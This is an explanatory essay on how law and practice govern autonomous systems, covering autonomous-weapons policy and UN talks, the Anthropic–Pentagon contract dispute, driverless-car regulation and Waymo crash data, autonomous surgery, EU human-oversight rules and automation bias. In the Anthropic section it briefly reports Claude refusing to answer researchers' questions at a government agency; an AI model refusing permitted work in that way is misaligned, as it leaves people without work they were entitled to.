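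An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before the armed forces receive it. The officials must confirm that the weapon can finish its attacks within the time the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask for instructions. This requirement partly answers Sharkey's worry about robots that keep searching long after anyone knows who is in the area. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

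Some weapons can skip the senior reviews, including weapons that attack only targets a human has chosen, jammers and other non-lethal weapons aimed at equipment, and supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attack and don't select people as targets. This last exemption is close to John Canning's rule that machines should target machines. The Phalanx gun would qualify for it when defending a ship in automatic mode. A sentry gun that chose which people to shoot would need both reviews.

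The US could still use the sentry gun if the officials approved it, so the directive is not a ban. Human Rights Watch at first described it as a moratorium of up to ten years on lethal autonomous weapons, but it is a weak moratorium because the Pentagon's own officials can lift it for any weapon. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews if the military need is urgent.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the core stayed the same, and the Pentagon updated it because of new technology, changes in the department's organisation, and a different security environment. The revision also extended the exemption for supervised defences to those protecting uncrewed vehicles, so slightly more weapons could skip the senior reviews.

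A bigger change may be coming. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days from 5 June to issue an update, and ordered annual reviews after that. He wanted military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and commanders to remain accountable, but the memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. Its closest substitute is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop.

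Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thought the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) shows that other senators wanted to write some rules themselves. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

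The Pentagon had already changed its doctrine for choosing targets in an unpublished revision from April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Pentagon planners expect to move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and think the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the planners were writing about the future.

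### Judgement or control?

Campaigners wanted something stricter than "appropriate" judgment. In 2013 the British group Article 36 began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it would not be enough. In later papers, the group argued that control requires:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings
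- a human decision at the right time, with a chance to intervene
- someone who is accountable for the result

In 2016, Sharkey ranked weapons by how much a human is involved. He thought it best for a person to consider each target before starting an attack. He distrusted systems in which a person approves the machine's choice, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. He thought it unacceptable to give a person only a brief chance to veto an attack.

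Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds within ten square miles over the next half hour. She knows that all the vehicles there belong to the enemy. The US could say that she has exercised appropriate judgment. Article 36 would ask how reliably the drone recognises tanks and whether anyone could call it back. Sharkey would object that the drone, not the commander, chooses which tanks to destroy. If the drone searched for 24 hours instead, her information could be badly out of date by the end, and even the US argument would be weaker.

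The term "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was vague, so governments could support it without agreeing on which weapons it would exclude. That vagueness is useful for starting negotiations, but a treaty that used the term would need to define it.

### Talks that one country can block

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the treaty and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

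Progress has been slow. In 2013 the members asked only for an informal meeting "to discuss" the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 they replaced such meetings with an official expert group. The group's 2021 instructions were to "elaborate" possible measures (UN, 2022). In 2023 the members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding statement.

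The main result of the first years was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Governments should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, and they should avoid treating the technology as though it were human. Sharkey had made this last point when he objected to giving a robot "guilt". The principles don't forbid any weapon, which helps explain why every member could accept them.

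At the review conference in December 2021, supporters of a treaty failed to get negotiations started. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributed the failure to opposition from Russia, the United States and others. The American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

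Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It passed a second in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". These votes show how much support international rules have, but they can't oblige any country to negotiate.

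### Which weapons would a treaty ban?

Most supporters now want a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would be narrower than the ban Sharkey's committee proposed in 2009, and could leave automatic missile defences in place.

The two tiers leave room for a large disagreement about which weapons belong in the first. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the others, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Under either proposal, an army could keep the Phalanx gun but couldn't let a sentry gun choose which people to shoot.

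The ICRC's ban on targeting people is a version of Canning's rule and has the same weakness, because a weapon that attacks trucks also kills their drivers. That is a good reason for the second tier, under which a commander could release such a weapon over a column of military trucks but not over a motorway.

China has proposed a much narrower prohibition. In 2018 it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features, the ban would cover almost nothing. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate ones. The ban also wouldn't cover a sentry gun with fixed programming, because the gun doesn't learn. Sparrow's definition of autonomy left out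 such guns too.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The Pentagon's definition mentions only selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" could create a loophole, since a government might argue that an operator had already identified the targets by loading pictures of enemy vehicles into the weapon. The *Rolling text* also notes that no part of the draft has consensus until all of it does.

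Delegates spent much of a September 2025 session on this part of the draft, including new ICRC wording on a weapon's critical functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The following March, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

### The agreements of 2026

The experts finished on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch later told a UN committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus, according to a UN transcript (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that the Dutch foreign minister welcomed this, but that campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling.

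Reaching agreement seems to have meant giving up important safeguards. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day getting passages removed from the draft. According to three people who knew about the closed meetings, these passages required AI systems to behave predictably and reliably, armies to take ethics into account, and a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, twice as many as other countries had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

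The US had a plausible military reason to oppose a human check on every target, though an exception for missile defence could have addressed that concern. Its objection to the word "reliably" is harder to explain, because Trump had demanded reliable AI from his own armed forces three months earlier. Perhaps the US was willing to set that standard for itself but didn't want other countries to judge its compliance.

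The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a two-tier protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons argued over a few words until after four o'clock on Saturday morning, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced organisers to cancel some formal sessions. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and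 recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

This is a small step forward from 2023, because the group's task is now to produce the whole instrument, not just its elements. But the members will still need consensus in 2028, so the countries that opposed binding rules in 2026 could refuse.

### Where governments stand

| Country or group | Position |
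|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules and has said it prefers a non-binding text |
| Russia | Opposes binding rules and has delayed talks with procedural objections |
| Israel | Opposed the call for binding rules in 2026 |
| China | Has supported a ban on using a very narrow class of weapons |
| India | Voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution |
| Brazil, Austria and five others | Proposed negotiations on binding rules in 2026 |
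| Ukraine | Supported a protocol or was willing to accept one |

The opponents are mostly countries that make such weapons or expect to use them. Ukraine relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, but it was among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

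Estimates of support for a treaty vary. The ICRC said 163 countries voted in October 2026 for a General Assembly resolution calling for an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 countries favoured binding rules within a short time. The lower figure is a better guide to how many might sign a strong treaty, since a country can vote for an "instrument" that it hopes will be weak.

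Those countries could negotiate without the others. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after the same convention had produced only modest restrictions. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be much stronger, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out. It might still influence them if enough of their allies and arms buyers joined. The landmine treaty reduced production and trade even in some countries that never signed, but fast autonomous weapons would be harder to give up than mines.

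### What armies have used

Autonomous weapons have probably been used in recent wars, but it's difficult to prove that a particular machine chose a particular victim. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) noted that public information doesn't always show how much humans were involved in individual attacks.

The most famous case is from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that government-aligned forces had hunted retreating soldiers in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It didn't say that the drone had chosen its own targets on that occasion, or that it had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that a human operator had to approve attacks. Many newspapers still took the report to describe the first attack on people by an autonomous drone.

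In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can follow a target for the last part of the flight once an operator has selected it, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. A human still picks the target, so these drones aren't autonomous weapons in the usual sense, but they support Sparrow's 2007 prediction that jamming would push armies to rely less on operators. The next step would be to let a drone find its own target after losing contact.

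The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure sometimes causes confusion because it includes drones that people steer all the way to the target. Activists told AP that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few cases but were not yet widely used. The Pentagon clearly expects more of them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply robotic and autonomous systems across the armed forces.

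AI has had a larger role in suggesting targets for people to approve. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently.

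According to Главком's summary of a Washington Post report, American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many analysts may have shared the work, so we can't tell from this rate how long anyone spent on each target. Still, at that pace, a rule that only requires human approval might achieve little. A treaty that covers only weapons that fire by themselves wouldn't apply to these strikes.

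### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was over a supplier's limits on how its product could be used, which didn't feature in the main proposals of the late 2000s. During talks over a $200 million contract, the company wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Neither the directive nor any treaty forbids autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" could include them.

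Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported. This position is closer to Heyns's moratorium than to a permanent ban, because better models could remove the objection. The Pentagon replied that a private company shouldn't dictate how the armed forces operate. That concern about democratic control is reasonable, but it doesn't mean a company must sell a product for every legal use.

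The dispute became public in February 2026. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws that let the department exclude a supplier from its contracts. Meanwhile, The Week noted that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, and the two courts ruled differently. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one of the designations. She wrote that if the Pentagon was really worried, it "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

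On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges decided that the law before them, unlike the law in the California case, does not require a bad motive. Neither court had to decide whether an autonomous weapon would be lawful.

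Trump's June memorandum makes it harder for other companies to impose similar limits. It requires the armed forces to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year.

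In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

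## How did the civilian proposals fare in law and practice?

Lawmakers have done the most about driving, where Britain plans to move responsibility from the person in the car to a company. In surgery, a robot has carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself, but only on organs from dead pigs. EU law gives people some protection against decisions a machine makes alone, though a newer duty to have humans oversee high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. California and China now have rules for companion chatbots.

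### Nevada finds a driver for the driverless car

The Royal Academy of Engineering had wanted the British government to consider regulating driverless cars early. In June 2011, before anyone could buy one, Nevada's governor signed a law requiring the state's motor vehicle department to authorise autonomous cars and set safety standards. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, reported that the bill passed by 36 votes to 6 in one house and 20 to 1 in the other. He knew of no law against driverless cars, so Nevada was probably permitting something already legal.

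The technology was awkward to define. Justia's *NRS 482A.020* (2011) defines artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", which arguably covers cruise control. The department then excluded lane-keeping, emergency braking and similar aids, unless the car could also do all the driving without anyone continuously monitoring it.

The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) made whoever engaged a car's self-driving system its legal driver, even if that person wasn't in the car. A woman who sent her car across town to collect a parcel was therefore the driver if it ran a red light. To get the required $5 licence endorsement, she had to acknowledge that traffic law applied to her. This resembled the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens wanted generals to sign, except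 that a general knows far more about the risks than she would.

The rules for testing were stricter. A company had to show that its cars had driven 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, and post a bond of $1 million to $3 million. Two trained people had to be in the car and watch for faults, with one of them ready to take over. The car also had to save its sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. Before a dealer could sell an autonomous car, either the manufacturer or a licensed facility had to certify it.

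### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

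Uber was relying on Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. The previous autumn, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person, as Nevada required, might well have seen Herzberg in time.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

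Vasquez wasn't doing her job, so some blame is fair. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and the investigators also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly and failing to supervise its operators. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Matthias had worried that nobody could fairly answer for a machine's mistakes. In Tempe, Vasquez was readily held responsible under the law, though she had the least power over how the system worked.

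Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In the other, in October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that hid what the car had done, and agreed to a $500,000 fine for the report rather than for the car's driving.

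### Britain shifts responsibility to a company

Britain's approach was the opposite of Nevada's. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government authorises a vehicle and identifies the features that let it pass a "self-driving test". While such a feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and doesn't commit an offence if the car drives badly. She must still take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

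Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, insurers will meet injured people's civil claims under an earlier law. If a company breaks its regulatory duties and causes loss or "annoyance", the government can also order it to put things right.

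If an authorised car kills a cyclist, her family should get compensation without having to decide whether to blame a programmer. But there may be no criminal trial, because nobody would face a charge of dangerous driving. The company could be fined or lose its authorisation, and withholding safety information is a crime. Sparrow would see this as a gap in responsibility that Parliament created on purpose. The arrangement seems reasonable for road accidents, which nobody intends, as long as the regulator is willing to take cars off the road.

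The Academy asked how safe an autonomous system should be. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the government's safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes a second aim, that road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without these vehicles.

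The first aim is more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. But courts already use a similar test for careless driving, and they apply it to particular mistakes, not to crash rates. The phrase doesn't settle whether a car would pass if it had an excellent record but occasionally did something no careful driver would do.

Few people have had a chance to find out how the civilian proposals fared in law and practice. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

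### How safe are robotaxis?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

Comparing Waymo's crashes with human drivers' is hard because until 2025 federal rules required companies to report any contact, while people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024, and removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether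 a reasonable person would have called the police, and answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Given the sample size, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

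Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and later years. The two can be set side by side for crashes that injured someone:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
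| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The reductions are almost identical, but the rates behind them differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo counts more minor injuries, adds an estimate of unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The agreement between such different methods is reassuring, but the gap in rates shows how much they depend on choices that headlines leave out.

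Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers, at the rate in their data, would have had about 1.1, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The newer figures for serious injuries are stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. But Waymo doesn't count a case until it obtains the police report, and three more cases would lower the reduction to about 90%.

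Waymo cars have since been involved in several fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. It also counted 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, but the fleet was growing fast. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

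There are better reasons for caution:

- Both comparisons exclude freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes.
- About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.
- Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage data for the IIHS comparison, so the results may not apply to its competitors.

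Infobae also reports a complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones, so the result may partly reflect automatic braking. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the cars they would replace, but finding out whether the software drives better than a person requires a comparison with people in equally modern cars.

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. The American evidence therefore shows that Waymo beats a lower standard than Britain's, which is that of a careful and competent driver. A crash rate 68% below average might well meet the British standard too, but nobody has measured the crash rate of such drivers.

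Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, once while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. One software fault can affect the whole fleet, as it can with armed robots that run the same program.

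The US still has no uniform federal rules for autonomous cars, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on some, including requirements for how the cars behave on the road. The government has also proposed allowing highly automated cars to have no brake pedal, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The Academy had asked whether anyone should build a machine that its operator can't shut down. A button that asks the car to pull over may be safer than a pedal, because a passenger reading a book is a poor judge of when to brake.

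Better data haven't persuaded the public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites a Gallup poll in which 13% of Americans considered self-driving cars the safest option on the road, down five percentage points from 2018. The Royal Academy of Engineering didn't consult members of the public for its 2009 roundtable, but it and its partners did so for a later briefing on autonomous systems, and they called for more public involvement before new systems come into use.

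### A robot operates on a pig's gallbladder

The Academy's surgical robot, which learns from past operations and then fails, is no longer hypothetical, although it hasn't yet operated on a person. In July 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, mainly at Johns Hopkins University, reported an experiment in which a robot carried out one stage of removing a gallbladder without human help.

The robot had to clip and cut the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. Kim's team divided this into 17 steps and trained the system with about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. One part of the software analyzes the video and issues an instruction in plain English, such as to grab the duct or move the left arm to the right. A second part turns the instruction into movements. If a grip fails, the first part can detect this and issue an instruction to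 try again. A surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it, and the system can learn from the correction.

The robot completed every step on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had trained on, but it took longer than an expert surgeon. It still worked when the team changed its starting position and added dye that looked like blood.

Eight successes out of eight is impressive for research but is little evidence of safety. A robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 10% chance of completing eight operations without a failure. Surgeons injure the bile duct in perhaps 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show with 95% confidence that a robot was no worse, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury. The organs in the test also didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and the robot didn't have to cut the gallbladder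 away from the liver.

Robots like this need many examples, and *SurgVIL* (2026) proposes training surgical robots on open-source videos of operations. That would make it even harder to identify who a robot learned a fatal habit from, since the videos might show surgeons who don't know the robot exists.

Regulators have no separate rules for autonomous surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a surgical robot as a medical device, according to its risks and intended use, and leaves the practice of medicine mostly to the states. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at the lowest level of autonomy, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control. Only 6% reached a level where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approves. One commercial system, for example, removes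 prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon has marked what to cut. This is close to the simpler robot the Academy expected to see in trials in 2010.

The FDA has made more progress on machines that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan in advance that sets out which software changes it will make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a fresh approval for each update. This works for a company that retrains its robot in the laboratory every few months, but much less well for a robot that changes its own behaviour between patients, because nobody would have tested the new behaviour before the robot used it in surgery.

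### Decisions a machine may not make alone

The Academy had insisted that ethical choices should not be left to programmers. At the time, a little-used article of a 1995 European directive already limited automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced it in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a machine if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

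The exceptions are large. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human look at it, and can contest it.

Companies can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", a loophole that courts have partly closed. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard a case about Uber cutting off drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. Later that year the European Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. Under that ruling, Article 22 still applies when a bank employee reviews the decision but nearly always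 follows the score.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their results, and ignore or reverse those results. The person must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state", using a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the main weakness of a plain off switch, which is that stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous.

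These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Six days beforehand, a new law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards weren't ready. Until the duties take effect, a rejected job applicant in the EU must rely on Article 22 and ordinary employment law.

California adopted a narrower rule in September 2026, when it banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated employment decisions the year before. The new rule requires human involvement in one of the most serious decisions an employer makes, but its value will depend on what that person has to do, because a manager could confirm 200 dismissals in an afternoon with little review of each.

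### Do human overseers notice mistakes?

All these rules rely on a person to catch at least some of the machine's errors. Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people often fail to do so, and they call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily "automation bias".

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that alerted them to most problems but missed a few. These students noticed 59% of the problems the computer missed, while students working without it noticed 97% of the same problems.

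Expertise helps people catch a machine's errors, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
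|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, and when it was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the cases right. Since this was an experiment with no patients waiting for the results, radiologists might be more careful in a clinic, though they would also be busier.

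Article 14 requires designers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but this may not do much good. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that simple practice or instructions don't remove the bias. Ben Green went further in a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms. He argued that requiring oversight can do harm because it reassures people about a faulty system while moving the blame to the employee who was meant to catch the faults, a description that fits what happened in Tempe.

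Other evidence suggests that people don't always defer. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the human did worse. The most encouraging study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes showed them the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were more likely to override the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

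Unlike the radiologists in the experiment, those workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. This suggests that an overseer is most useful when she has information the machine doesn't, because a person who sees only the machine's output has little to check it against.

Employers can also change how people work. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on bad AI suggestions if they had to make their own decision first, although they liked this arrangement less. Airport screening software sometimes inserts a picture of a fake weapon into an X-ray image to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An employer could similarly test the managers who review dismissals by slipping in a few cases that any careful manager ought to reject. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 explicitly requires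 anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

### Companions that only appear to care

The critics of robot care expected the trouble to come from robots with bodies. The first laws are mainly about chatbots, which are cheaper than robots and reached millions of people first. California passed its law in October 2025, after parents had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. Since January 2026 it has required companies that offer companion chatbots to:

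- tell users that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those children

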